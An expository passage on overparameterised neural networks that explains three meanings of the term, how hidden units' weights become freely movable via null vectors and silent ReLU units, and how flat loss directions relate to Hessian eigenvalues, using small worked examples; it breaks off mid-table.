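# Overparameterisation and freely movable weights: when a network's loss is insensitive to some parameter directions

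## Networks, training loss and three meanings of "overparameterised"

A neural network is a function built from many simple units, and its behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. The training loss is a single number that measures how far off the outputs still are. We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape over the space of all parameter settings, with training as a walk downhill.

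Many networks have more parameters than their training examples can determine. The loss then has flat directions, in which some parameters, or some combinations of them, can change without changing the loss. These directions affect whether training gets stuck, whether separate good solutions connect, and where training ends up. Researchers usually call the surplus of parameters overparameterisation, but they use the word for at least three different things.

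### A network with one hidden layer

One hidden layer is enough to show most of the effects. The network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and feeds it to m hidden units. Hidden unit j multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights wⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ (its bias) and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function. The unit then multiplies the result by its outgoing weights aⱼ, and the output of the network is the sum over all units:

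f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

With K outputs, each aⱼ is a list of K numbers. Researchers call this a "two-layer" network because it has two layers of weights. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) uses the same unit-by-unit form, without the biases. Each unit has d incoming weights, one bias and K outgoing weights, so the network has P = m(d + 1 + K) parameters, plus K more if the outputs have their own biases. In a deeper network, the outputs of one hidden layer are the inputs of the next.

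The most common activation function here is ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU unit therefore contributes nothing to the output on samples where its weighted sum is negative. Leaky ReLU instead multiplies negative numbers by a small slope, such as 0.01, so its units still contribute on those samples.

### Training loss, interpolation and the feature matrix

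Write θ for the full list of P parameters, and let the training data consist of N inputs x₁, …, x_N with targets y₁, …, y_N. The squared training loss adds up the squared errors over all samples and all K outputs:

L(θ) = ‖f(x₁) − y₁‖² + … + ‖f(x_N) − y_N‖²

Some authors average the loss over the samples and others multiply it by ½, which rescales the landscape but leaves every flat direction flat. For classification, practitioners usually prefer cross-entropy, which converts the K outputs into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Cross-entropy never reaches zero at finite weights, so it may have no minimum, only a value that training can approach.

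A network interpolates its training data when the squared loss is exactly zero, that is, when f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every sample. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) treats this as a system of equations, with one equation for each of the K outputs on each of the N samples. Training then amounts to solving N × K equations in P unknowns, the network's parameters.

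The feature matrix Φ is the N-by-m table of each hidden unit's output on each training sample, with σ(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ) in row i and column j. If the incoming weights and biases are fixed, the training outputs are Φ times the outgoing weights, so the system is linear in those weights. *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Hein, 2017) defines one such matrix for every layer of a deep network.

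**Example A** uses this. It has two samples, with inputs 1 and 2 and targets 1 and 3, and three ReLU units, all with incoming weight 1 and with biases 0, −1 and 1. Its feature matrix, with the targets alongside, is:

| | Unit 1 (bias 0) | Unit 2 (bias −1) | Unit 3 (bias 1) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x = 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The outgoing weights interpolate the data when a₁ + 2a₃ = 1 and 2a₁ + a₂ + 3a₃ = 3. These two equations in three unknowns have a line of solutions, which includes (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 2, 1). At (1, 1, 0) the third unit contributes nothing to the output, so its incoming weight and bias can take any value without changing the output. All solutions on the line give the same outputs on the training inputs, but they can differ elsewhere. For example, at x = 0 the weights (1, 1, 0) give output 0 and the weights (−1, 2, 1) give output 1.

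### Gradient, Jacobian and Hessian

**Example B** is smaller still, with one sample (input 1, target 1) and one hidden unit that has no bias and uses the identity activation, σ(z) = z. With incoming weight w and outgoing weight v, the output is vw and the loss is (1 − vw)². *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses it as its simplest non-convex example. The loss is zero wherever vw = 1, which is a curve with two branches, one through (v, w) = (1, 1), (2, ½) and (100, 0.01) and the other through (−1, −1). Unlike the line of solutions in Example A, this set is curved, so a point between two solutions can have a positive loss. For example, the midpoint of (2, ½) and (½, 2) is (1.25, 1.25), where the loss is about 0.32.

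Three collections of derivatives describe the loss near a given parameter setting. The gradient ∇L lists the P first derivatives of the loss and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − η∇L, where η is the learning rate.

The Jacobian J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. It has a row for each output on each training sample and a column for each parameter, so its size is NK by P. If r is the vector of the NK errors (output minus target), the chain rule gives ∇L = 2Jᵀr. In Example B the Jacobian is the single row (w, v), because the derivative of vw is w with respect to v and v with respect to w. At v = 2 and w = 1 the error is 1, the Jacobian is (1, 2), and the gradient is (2, 4).

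The Hessian H is the P-by-P matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how the slope changes from place to place. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of mutually perpendicular directions, and a zero eigenvalue means the loss is flat to second order along that direction. Example B has one such direction at every point of its curve of minima.

ReLU has a corner at zero, so it has no derivative there. This matters in Example A because the second unit's weighted sum at x = 1 is exactly 0. Derivatives with respect to the outgoing weights are unaffected, but those with respect to that unit's incoming weight and bias may not exist.

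### Three meanings of one word

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) could not point to a formal definition of overparameterisation that everyone agrees on. In work on loss landscapes, the word usually has one of three meanings.

The most common meaning is that the network has more parameters than training constraints, P > NK. This definition treats training as solving a system of equations, which usually has many solutions when there are more unknowns than equations. Papers often compare P with the number of samples N alone, as Cooper (2018) does in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*. This makes no difference with one output per sample, but K outputs per sample multiply the number of constraints by K, as Cooper also notes.

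Other authors call a network overparameterised when at least one hidden layer has more units than there are training samples, m > N. The better word for this is "wide", a correction Sun and colleagues make when they introduce their section on overparameterised networks. This threshold matters because if the feature matrix Φ has at least N columns and its N rows are linearly independent, the outgoing weights alone can fit any targets exactly.

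A network can have P > NK without being wide. For example, a network with two ReLU units, one input, one output and no output bias has six parameters. Three samples at x = 1, 2 and 3 impose only three constraints, but there are still fewer units than samples. The network can fit some targets exactly. For instance, 2·ReLU(x − ½) − 3·ReLU(x − 2) fits the values 1, 3 and 2. But no choice of the six parameters reaches zero loss on the targets 1, −1 and 1, because these change sign twice and a sum of two ReLU units in one variable changes sign at most once as x increases.

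A third unit removes the obstacle. If all three units have incoming weight 1 and their biases are 0, −1 and −2, they output (1, 2, 3), (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 1) on the three samples. The first target fixes the first outgoing weight at 1, the second target then fixes the next weight at −3, and the third fixes the last at 4. This method also fits any other three targets. Essentially the same staggering lets a network with N units and 2N + d parameters fit any labels on N distinct samples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, and Cooper adapted it to smooth activations. The result establishes that such parameters exist, but not that gradient descent will find them.

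Practical networks usually have more parameters than constraints (P > NK) but no layer as wide as the number of training samples. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The network has 1,209,866 parameters for 500,000 constraints, but only 512 units for 50,000 samples. It classified every training image correctly, and when they replaced the labels with random ones, it fitted 99.34% of those. Even the unusually large layers that Nguyen and Hein list in support of their width assumption are too narrow to satisfy it, with 10,000 units for 50,000 samples in one case and 400,000 units for 1.1 million samples in another.

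In the third meaning, a network is overparameterised if it has more units than it needs to represent a given target function. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* and note that it differs from comparing parameters with samples. Şimşek and colleagues write the width as m = r* + h, where r* is the smallest width that reaches zero loss and h is the number of extra units. The definition is clear when the target is itself a small network that the researchers chose, but nobody knows r* for photographs or text. Sareen and colleagues argue that any target has some sufficient width, by the universal approximation theorems. Those theorems guarantee an approximation to any chosen accuracy, not an exact match, so the "needed" width may depend on how much error one tolerates.

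Mixing the meanings can lead to false conclusions. Theorists often credit overparameterisation with making gradient descent reach zero loss, and they usually prove this for a finite training set and a very large network. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) studies a target that consists of one ReLU unit. It averages the loss over unlimited random inputs, so no network has more parameters than constraints or more units than samples. When the trained network has one unit, the loss falls exponentially in the number of training steps. With two or more, it falls only as the inverse cube of that number, so doubling the training time divides the loss by about eight. This slowdown from extra units does not contradict the finite-data theorems, because they concern a different kind of surplus.

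Gastpar and colleagues point out that two networks can compute exactly the same functions with very different numbers of parameters. In Example B, the product vw acts as a single number u, and the loss (1 − u)² has one isolated minimum at u = 1. The curve of solutions appears because that number is written as a product of two. Such redundancy is a serious objection to using P as a measure of a network's capacity when the aim is to predict performance on new data. It is much less of an objection when studying flat directions, since redundant parameters are one of the things that produce them.

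The table compares the networks described so far with the baseline network in *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026). The baseline has 256 inputs, three hidden layers of 128 units and ten outputs, and Lanzillotta and Hofmann trained it on 60,000 images of handwritten digits.

| Network | P | NK | Widest layer | N | P > NK? | Wide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 | yes | yes |
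| Two units, three samples | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | yes | no |
| Example B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| Zhang and colleagues, 512 units | 1,209,866 | 500,000 | 512 | 50,000 | yes | no |
| Lanzillotta and Hofmann, baseline | 67,210 | 600,000 | 128 | 60,000 | no | no |

Example A also has more units than it needs to fit its data, since the single unit 2·ReLU(x − ½) passes through both points. Example B needs all of its units to fit its data.

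The baseline in the last row has slightly more parameters than images, so it would count as overparameterised if each image imposed one constraint. Each image imposes ten, one per output, so the network has nine times as many constraints as parameters. Lanzillotta and Hofmann nevertheless found large, many-dimensional regions of its parameter space in which the outputs on a 10,000-image sample of the training data hardly change. Having more parameters than constraints guarantees some freedom to move the weights, at least to first order, but this result shows that it isn't necessary.

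Large language models are even further from having more parameters than constraints. According to *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), LLaMA3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and each token the model must predict adds at least one constraint. Liu and colleagues suggest the term "almost over-parameterized" for very large models trained on very large datasets. They conjecture that the loss landscape resembles an overparameterised one while the loss is still high, even if no parameter setting fits the data exactly.

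Unless qualified, "overparameterised" below means P > NK, and "wide" means m > N. Neither inequality describes how the weights can move without changing the loss. Further questions are when one unit's incoming weights can move a finite distance without changing any training output, how many independent flat directions a solution has, and how many of them would survive the addition of a new sample. Measurements on trained networks can show how common such directions are in practice. Theory is needed to determine whether width removes the places where training could get stuck, and whether the best solutions form a connected set, as the line in Example A does and the two branches in Example B do not. Other questions concern how gradient descent moves when most directions are flat, which of the many solutions it reaches, and whether flatness there helps predict performance on new data.

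## How a hidden unit's weights become free to move

A unit's weight vector is freely movable if it can move a finite distance, with all other parameters fixed, while every training output stays the same. In Example A, unit 3's incoming weight and bias are freely movable when the outgoing weights are (1, 1, 0), because its own outgoing weight is zero. If a layer has more units than there are training samples, its outgoing weights can always move to a point where some unit's outgoing weight is zero, without changing the training outputs along the way.

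### Sliding along a null vector

With the incoming weights and biases fixed, the training outputs are Φa, where a is the list of m outgoing weights. A null vector of Φ is a nonzero list n of m numbers with Φn = 0. Adding any multiple of n to the outgoing weights changes no training output, because Φ(a + tn) = Φa + tΦn = Φa. Φn = 0 is a system of N equations in m unknowns, so a null vector always exists when m is greater than N.

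Example A has three units and two samples, and its null vector is (2, −1, −1). At x = 1 the units output 1, 0 and 2, and 2·1 − 1·0 − 1·2 = 0. At x = 2 they output 2, 1 and 3, and 2·2 − 1·1 − 1·3 = 0. The outgoing weights (3, 0, −1) fit the data. Subtracting multiples of the null vector from them gives:

| Multiple subtracted | Outgoing weights | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
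| 0 | (3, 0, −1) | 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 | 6 + 0 − 3 = 3 |
| ½ | (2, ½, −½) | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 | 4 + ½ − 1½ = 3 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 |
| 1½ | (0, 1½, ½) | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1½ + 1½ = 3 |

Unit 2's outgoing weight is zero at the start, unit 3's reaches zero after adding the null vector once, and unit 1's after adding it one and a half times. In general, adding −aⱼ/nⱼ times the null vector brings unit j's outgoing weight from its starting value aⱼ to zero, if the null vector's entry nⱼ for that unit is non-zero.

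At (1, 1, 0), changing unit 3's incoming weight from 1 to −4 and its bias from 1 to 10 changes the unit's outputs on the two samples from 2 and 3 to 6 and 2. The network still outputs 1 and 3 because the unit's outgoing weight is zero. The same change at (3, 0, −1) would move the network's outputs to −3 and 4. So the outgoing weight has to reach zero before the incoming weights move, and stay there while they do.

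With K outputs, each unit has K outgoing weights, and all of them must reach zero before its incoming weights are free. Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proved that many units can reach this state at once. Let r be the rank of Φ, the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent. Some set of r units has linearly independent columns, and every other unit's column is a weighted sum of those r columns. The other units' outgoing weights can therefore move onto the r units in the same proportions. In Example A, unit 3's column is twice unit 1's column minus unit 2's, so moving the outgoing weight −1 off unit 3 adds −2 to unit 1 and +1 to unit 2, which turns (3, 0, −1) into (1, 1, 0). Moving the weights of all the other units in this way leaves m − r units with zero outgoing weights to every output. In a layer of 1,000 units with 100 training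 samples, r is at most 100, so at least 900 units end up this way.

The argument doesn't depend on the targets, so it holds at any loss value, not only at solutions. It also holds for any hidden layer of a deep network, with the width of the next layer in place of K. If the next layer's weighted sums stay the same on every training sample, so does everything after them.

A free unit can be used to free another. Nguyen changes the free unit's incoming weights to match those of a second unit, which doesn't change the loss. The two units then have identical columns, so the second unit's outgoing weights can be moved to the copy, which frees the second unit. In Example A, start from outgoing weights (1, 1, 0) and change unit 3's bias from 1 to −1, so that it copies unit 2. The outgoing weights can then go from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1), and the outputs are still 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 and 2 + 0 + 1 = 3.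 By repeating this, Nguyen can give every unit in the layer any incoming weights, one unit at a time. Nguyen uses this to prove when the best solutions form one connected set.

### The exact condition

With the incoming weights fixed, the outgoing weights can slide exactly when the rank of Φ is below m. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) states the slide under this condition, without requiring more units than samples. The condition always holds when m > N, because Φ has N rows and its rank cannot exceed N. With an output bias, m = N is enough to free a unit, because the bias acts as the outgoing weight of an extra unit that always outputs 1, which adds a column of ones to Φ.

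Narrower layers can also satisfy the condition if their features have low rank. In the simplest case, one ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias are the same positive multiple of another's, so the two units' columns are proportional for any number of samples. *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) gives a path that merges such units and leaves the spare ones at zero, while the training objective stays constant.

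Units with different incoming weights can also have dependent columns if they are active on the same samples. Each unit outputs w·x + b on those samples and zero on the rest, so their columns lie in a space of at most d + 1 dimensions, and any d + 2 of them are linearly dependent. Take five samples at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and three ReLU units with incoming weight 1 and biases −2.2, −2.5 and −2.8. All three are active only at 3, 4 and 5. The middle unit's output is the average of the other two on every sample, so (1, −2, 1) is a null vector, even though there are fewer units than samples. Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020), in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, studied networks with one input and pointed out that more units share an activation pattern as the network gets wider relative to the data.

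Units that are active on every sample are the extreme case, because together they act as a linear function. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gives an exact replacement for a group of such units whose inputs, incoming weights and biases are all non-negative. K + 1 ReLU units can produce the group's K outputs, apart from a constant added to each, no matter how large the group is.

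A free unit can be used to raise a layer's rank. In the 2019 paper, Nguyen frees a unit whose column depends on the others, then changes its bias until the column no longer does. Such a bias always exists if the unit's weighted sums differ from sample to sample and the rank is below N. Suppose a layer has two identical units with weight 1 and bias 0, and the inputs are 1 and 2. Both columns are (1, 2), so the rank is 1. Once the first unit's outgoing weight has been added to the second's, the first unit's bias can change to −1, which changes its column to (0, 1) and raises the rank to 2. The network's outputs stay the same throughout. A layer with at least N units can reach rank N this way.

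### ReLU units that output zero

If a ReLU unit's weighted sum is negative on every training sample, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the loss. The incoming weights and bias can also move, as long as no weighted sum rises above zero.

Suppose a unit with incoming weight 1 and bias −3 is added to Example A. Its weighted sums are −2 and −1, so it outputs zero on both samples. If the incoming weight stays at 1, the bias can take any value up to −2 without changing the loss. Above −2, the weighted sum at x = 2 becomes positive and the unit switches on. This limit disappears if the outgoing weight is first moved to zero, which doesn't change the loss while the unit outputs zero. The incoming weight and bias can then take any value.

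Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, distinguished these two ways for a surplus unit to have no effect. In what they call inactive propagation, the outgoing weights are zero and the incoming weights are arbitrary. In what they call inactive units, the unit outputs zero and the outgoing weights are arbitrary. A unit with a smooth activation such as tanh outputs zero on every input only at special incoming weights, so at a typical point where it has no effect, either its incoming or its outgoing weights are free, but not both. When a ReLU unit's weighted sums are all strictly negative, all d + 1 + K of its incoming and outgoing parameters can move at least a little at the same time.

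A silent unit's weights are easy to count as free, but gradient descent does not move them because their gradient is zero. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, calls a unit dead if it outputs zero on every input, and explains that ordinary training cannot switch it back on when the layers before it are fixed. One agent that learned to play Pong at expert level ended with only 3 of the 64 units in such a layer alive.

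Whether a unit counts as silent depends on the samples checked. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), the recommended penalty on unit activity left more than 30% of the hidden units inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens. Some of those units may be active on other tokens, so the share that is silent on all the training data may be smaller.

The weights of a unit that is active on only some samples are less free to move. If its outgoing weight is not zero, its weighted sum has to stay the same on the samples where it is active, but on the others the sum only has to stay at or below zero. Unit 2 of Example A has incoming weight 1 and bias −1, so its weighted sum is 0 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 2, and it is active only at x = 2. If the weight changes to 1 + s and the bias to −1 − 2s, the sum at x = 2 is still 2(1 + s) − 1 − 2s = 1, and the sum at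 x = 1 becomes −s. The unit's outputs therefore remain 0 and 1 for every positive s. For negative s, the unit switches on at x = 1 and the network's output there changes.

Each input to a hidden unit, with a 1 appended for the bias, is a list of d + 1 numbers. If the inputs on which the unit is active span q dimensions, its incoming weights and bias have d + 1 − q free directions, as Lanzillotta and Hofmann derive. A unit that receives 784 pixels and is active on 500 training images has at least 785 − 500 = 285 free directions. A unit that is active on many samples can still have free directions, because those inputs may span few dimensions.

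For each sample where the unit is inactive, the distance the weights can move before the unit switches on is the size of its weighted sum divided by the rate at which a step in the chosen direction raises that sum. The smallest of these distances is the distance to the first switch. At s = ½, unit 2 has weight 1½ and bias −2, so its weighted sum at x = 1 is −½. Moving back towards s = 0 raises that sum by 1/√5 per unit of distance, so the unit switches on after a distance of √5/2, or about 1.12. Lanzillotta and Hofmann's formula covers moves in all free directions at once, but it assumes that the weighted sums change linearly with the weights. This holds when only one layer changes, but when several layers change together, their weights multiply and the boundaries can be curved.

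### Weights orthogonal to every input

A hidden unit's incoming weights can also be free to move while the unit is active, whatever its activation function. Suppose a unit has two inputs and the only training inputs are (1, 1) and (2, 2). With incoming weights (3, 0), its weighted sums are 3 and 6. With (3 + t, −t), they are still 3 and 6 for every t, because (1, −1) is orthogonal to both inputs. At a new input such as (1, 0), though, the sum would change from 3 to 3 + t. The same is true of the weights attached to a pixel that is black in all training images, because they are always multiplied by zero.

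If the training inputs, each with its appended 1, span r dimensions, every unit in the layer has d + 1 − r such directions, so there is always at least one if d ≥ N. Lanzillotta and Hofmann prove that changes of any size along these directions leave the training outputs exactly the same, even when made in every layer at once. In the deeper hidden layers of their trained digit network, they found far fewer of these directions than directions due to partly active units.

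The null-vector slide is the same freedom in the next layer's weights. A hidden layer's outgoing weights are the next layer's incoming weights, and the rows of Φ are the next layer's inputs. In Example A, the output unit receives (1, 0, 2) on one sample and (2, 1, 3) on the other, and the null vector (2, −1, −1) is orthogonal to both.

### As many units as samples

If m = N and Φ has full rank, Φ has no nonzero null vector. Removing unit 3 from Example A gives such a network. Its feature matrix has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). With the incoming weights fixed, (1, 1) is the only choice of outgoing weights that fits the targets 1 and 3, so the outgoing weights cannot move, separately or together, without raising the loss.

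The network still has six parameters and only two constraints, so other combinations of parameters can move. For example, unit 1's incoming weight can change to 1 + s, its bias to −s and unit 2's outgoing weight to 1 − s. For s ≥ −2, unit 1 outputs 1 at x = 1 and 2 + s at x = 2, so the network outputs 1 and (2 + s) + (1 − s) = 3 and still fits the data. Below s = −2, unit 1 switches off at x = 2. At s = 1, unit 2's outgoing weight is zero, so its incoming weight and bias are free. Φ has full rank for every s from 0 to 1, which shows that a network needs a rank below m to reach a free unit only if the outgoing weights alone change.

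This works because one unit can fit these particular targets. Suppose instead that the network has two outputs, with targets (1, 0) on one sample and (0, 1) on the other. At any solution, Φ times the 2-by-2 matrix of outgoing weights must equal the identity matrix. The weight matrix is therefore invertible, so neither of its rows can be zero, and neither unit can be freed by setting its outgoing weights to zero. The weights can still move jointly, since one can change unit 1's bias slightly and solve for new outgoing weights. With N + 1 units, one could always be freed.

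### How far each kind of freedom extends

| Weights that move | Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weights, along a null vector | Rank of Φ below m | None |
| Incoming weights and bias of a unit | Its outgoing weights are all zero | None |
| Incoming weights and biases, orthogonally to all training inputs | These inputs, with the appended 1, span fewer than d + 1 dimensions | None |
| Outgoing weights of a ReLU unit | It is silent on all training samples | None |
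| Incoming weights and bias of a silent ReLU unit | Its outgoing weights are not all zero | The unit switches on for some sample |
| Incoming weights and bias of a partly active ReLU unit | Its active inputs span fewer than d + 1 dimensions | The unit switches on for an inactive sample |

The limits in the last two rows apply only in some directions. Unit 2 can move any distance when s is positive, and a silent unit's bias can decrease without limit. The first three rows apply to leaky ReLU, but the last three do not, because leaky ReLU has no inactive samples.

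The argument so far considers only the training outputs. Weight decay also penalises the size of the weights, so if a unit's outgoing weights are zero, any nonzero incoming weights raise the objective. Mishkin and Pilanci (2023), in *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks*, show that a version of the slide can still remove units from networks with one hidden layer that are already optimal under weight decay. Their method looks for a linear dependence among the contributions of the active units, scales some contributions up and others down until one unit's contribution reaches zero, and repeats.

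The penalty stays constant during this procedure. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights by √c multiplies its contribution and its penalty by c, so the total penalty changes at a constant rate along the slide. If that rate were not zero, sliding in one direction would lower the penalty without changing the outputs, so the starting point would not have been optimal. The procedure stops when the remaining units' contributions are linearly independent, and Mishkin and Pilanci prove that no optimal solution then uses only some of those units. The removed units are idle, but unlike the free units above, they cannot move without raising the penalised loss.

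## Flat directions: what they are and how to count them

The free weights described so far move without changing any training output, and most of them move in straight lines. Researchers who study trained networks usually look for a weaker property, a zero or very small eigenvalue of the Hessian. Along a direction with a zero eigenvalue, the weights may move freely, or the loss may rise too slowly for second derivatives to detect. The word "flat" therefore has at least four meanings.

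### Four meanings of "flat"

A direction u is exactly flat along a straight line if the loss at θ + tu equals the loss at θ for every t in some interval around zero. The null-vector slide is an example. Networks have many such directions when every hidden layer has more units than the number of samples, N. Cooper (2020) proved in *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* that a flat linear subspace of (m + 1 − N)K dimensions passes through every point where the gradient is zero, where m is the width of the last hidden layer and K is the number of outputs. With 1,000 units, 100 samples and ten outputs, that is 9,010 dimensions. The 1 in the formula comes from the output bias.

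The loss can also be exactly flat along a curve. In Example B, whose loss is (1 − vw)², the solutions near (1, 1) form the curve vw = 1. Setting v to 1 + t and w to 1/(1 + t) keeps the loss at zero as t varies. The loss doesn't stay at zero along any straight line through (1, 1), because a straight line meets the curve at two points at most.

A direction is flat to second order if the slope and the curvature of the loss along it are both zero. At (1, 1), all four entries of Example B's Hessian are 2. Its eigenvalues are 4, for the direction (1, 1), and 0, for the direction (1, −1), which is tangent to the curve of solutions. A straight step along the tangent leaves the curve. At (1 + t, 1 − t) the output is 1 − t², so the loss is t⁴:

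| t | Loss along (1, −1) | Loss along (1, 1) | Loss along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0441 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 1.5625 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The flat direction also turns along the way. At (2, ½) it is (2, −½), much closer to the v axis. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues deal with both problems when they explore the solutions around a trained network in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026). Their method takes a small step along directions of near-zero curvature, then a few steps of gradient descent to restore the original outputs. If the outputs are still too far off, it recomputes the Hessian. With small recurrent networks trained to remember three binary signals, they moved the weights until the eight stable internal states that had stored the memories disappeared, while the task loss stayed below 0.01.

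A curve of minima always produces a zero eigenvalue of the Hessian, because the gradient is zero all along the curve and the Hessian times the tangent is the gradient's rate of change along it. But a zero eigenvalue does not always come from a curve of minima. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) counts the zero eigenvalues at a solution for networks that learn a target made of r* hidden units. In a network with d inputs and m hidden units, mr* − r*(r* + 1)/2 of them belong to directions tangent to the solution set. Another (d − r*)(m − r*) do not, and these appear only when the network has more units than the target. With 100 inputs, ten hidden units and a target of two units, 17 of the flat directions are tangent and 784 are not.

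The loss can have zero curvature in a direction that contains no other solutions. Suppose a network has two hidden units that square their weighted sums, with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the target is x₁². Changing the second unit's weights to (0, t) adds t²x₂² to the output, so the squared loss grows as t⁴. Its curvature at t = 0 is zero, but every nonzero t gives a positive loss.

Away from minima, zero eigenvalues are an even less reliable sign of flat directions. At v = w = 1/√3, Example B's Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along (1, 1), but the loss falls in that direction at about 1.09 per unit of distance. At the origin, the eigenvalues are 2 and −2, but the loss is exactly 1 along both axes, because the output vw is zero if either weight is. If a flat line passes through a minimum, the Hessian there must have a zero eigenvalue, because it has no negative eigenvalues to cancel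 the positive ones.

Finally, a direction is nearly flat if the loss along it changes by less than some tolerance over some distance, or if the curvature along it is below some threshold. The number of nearly flat directions depends on the threshold. Huang and colleagues count a direction if its eigenvalue is at most some fraction of the largest one, and that fraction ranges from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ across their experiments. In Lanzillotta and Hofmann's small digit networks, about 34% of directions had eigenvalues within 10⁻⁸ of zero, and 91% were within 10⁻⁴.

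It matters whether a flat direction keeps the loss constant or the outputs constant. At zero squared loss the two are equivalent, since only one set of outputs matches all the targets. At a higher loss, the outputs can change while the loss stays the same. For example, errors of 1 and 0 on two samples give the same squared loss as errors of 0 and 1. With cross-entropy, adding the same number to all K outputs on a sample leaves the probabilities, and so the loss, unchanged. Small output changes also barely affect the loss near a solution. An output change of size ε raises a squared loss of zero by only ε², so a change of 0.01 raises it by 0.0001.

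### Cooper's counting theorem

The solution set of Example B is a curve, so it has one dimension. Cooper's 2018 paper gives a general rule for the number of dimensions that applies to squared loss and almost any architecture.

Suppose the network has one output, so the list of errors r has one entry for each of the N samples. The solutions are the parameter settings θ where r(θ) = 0. Cooper assumes that the training inputs are distinct, that P is greater than N, and that the errors are infinitely differentiable functions of the parameters. One equation in P unknowns usually has a solution surface of P − 1 dimensions, and each further equation usually removes one more dimension, which suggests that N equations leave P − N dimensions.

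"Usually" can be replaced by the condition that 0 is a regular value of r. A list c of N numbers is a regular value of r if the Jacobian has rank N at every θ where r(θ) = c. Rank N means that the gradients of the N outputs are linearly independent, so a small parameter change can alter any one error, to first order, without altering the others. If 0 is a regular value, then by the implicit function theorem, N of the parameters are smooth functions of the other P − N near each solution. Those P − N parameters can vary freely there while the other N adjust, so the solution set is a smooth surface (a manifold) of P − N dimensions.

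If 0 is not a regular value, Cooper uses Sard's theorem, which states that the non-regular values of a smooth function have zero total volume. There are therefore regular values c arbitrarily close to 0, and adding cᵢ to each label yᵢ makes 0 a regular value of the new errors. So the solution set is either empty or a smooth manifold of P − N dimensions, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels. If the network has K outputs, there are NK errors and the dimension is P − NK.

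The theorem does not determine whether the solution set is in one piece. In Example B, the solution set has dimension 2 − 1 = 1, as predicted, but has two separate branches.

### Zero eigenvalues at a solution

The Jacobian also determines the curvature at a solution. The gradient of the loss is 2Jᵀr, and differentiating it once more gives two terms:

H = 2JᵀJ + 2(r₁∇²r₁ + r₂∇²r₂ + …)

The sum has one term for each of the NK errors, and ∇²rᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of error i. At zero loss all the errors are zero, so the sum vanishes and H = 2JᵀJ. The curvature along a direction u is then uᵀHu = 2‖Ju‖², which is zero exactly when Ju = 0, meaning that moving along u changes no training output to first order. So H has the same rank as J. Since J has NK rows, at most NK eigenvalues of H are positive, and the rest, at least P − NK, are zero.

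If the Jacobian has full rank NK, exactly P − NK eigenvalues are zero, and their eigenvectors are the tangent directions of the solution set. The number of zero eigenvalues is then the number of dimensions in which the weights can move.

The limit on the rank applies only at zero loss. At v = 2 and w = 1 in Example B, the error is 1. The eigenvalues of 2JᵀJ are 10 and 0, but the second term changes them to about 11.7 and −1.7. The loss curves downwards along the direction that the Jacobian maps to zero.

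Example A has nine parameters and two constraints, so the predicted dimension is seven. To check this, we need to move unit 2 off the corner of its ReLU. Changing its incoming weight to 1½ and its bias to −2 does this without changing its outputs. With outgoing weights (1, 1, 0), the Jacobian is:

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | w₁ | b₁ | w₂ | b₂ | w₃ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
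| x = 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

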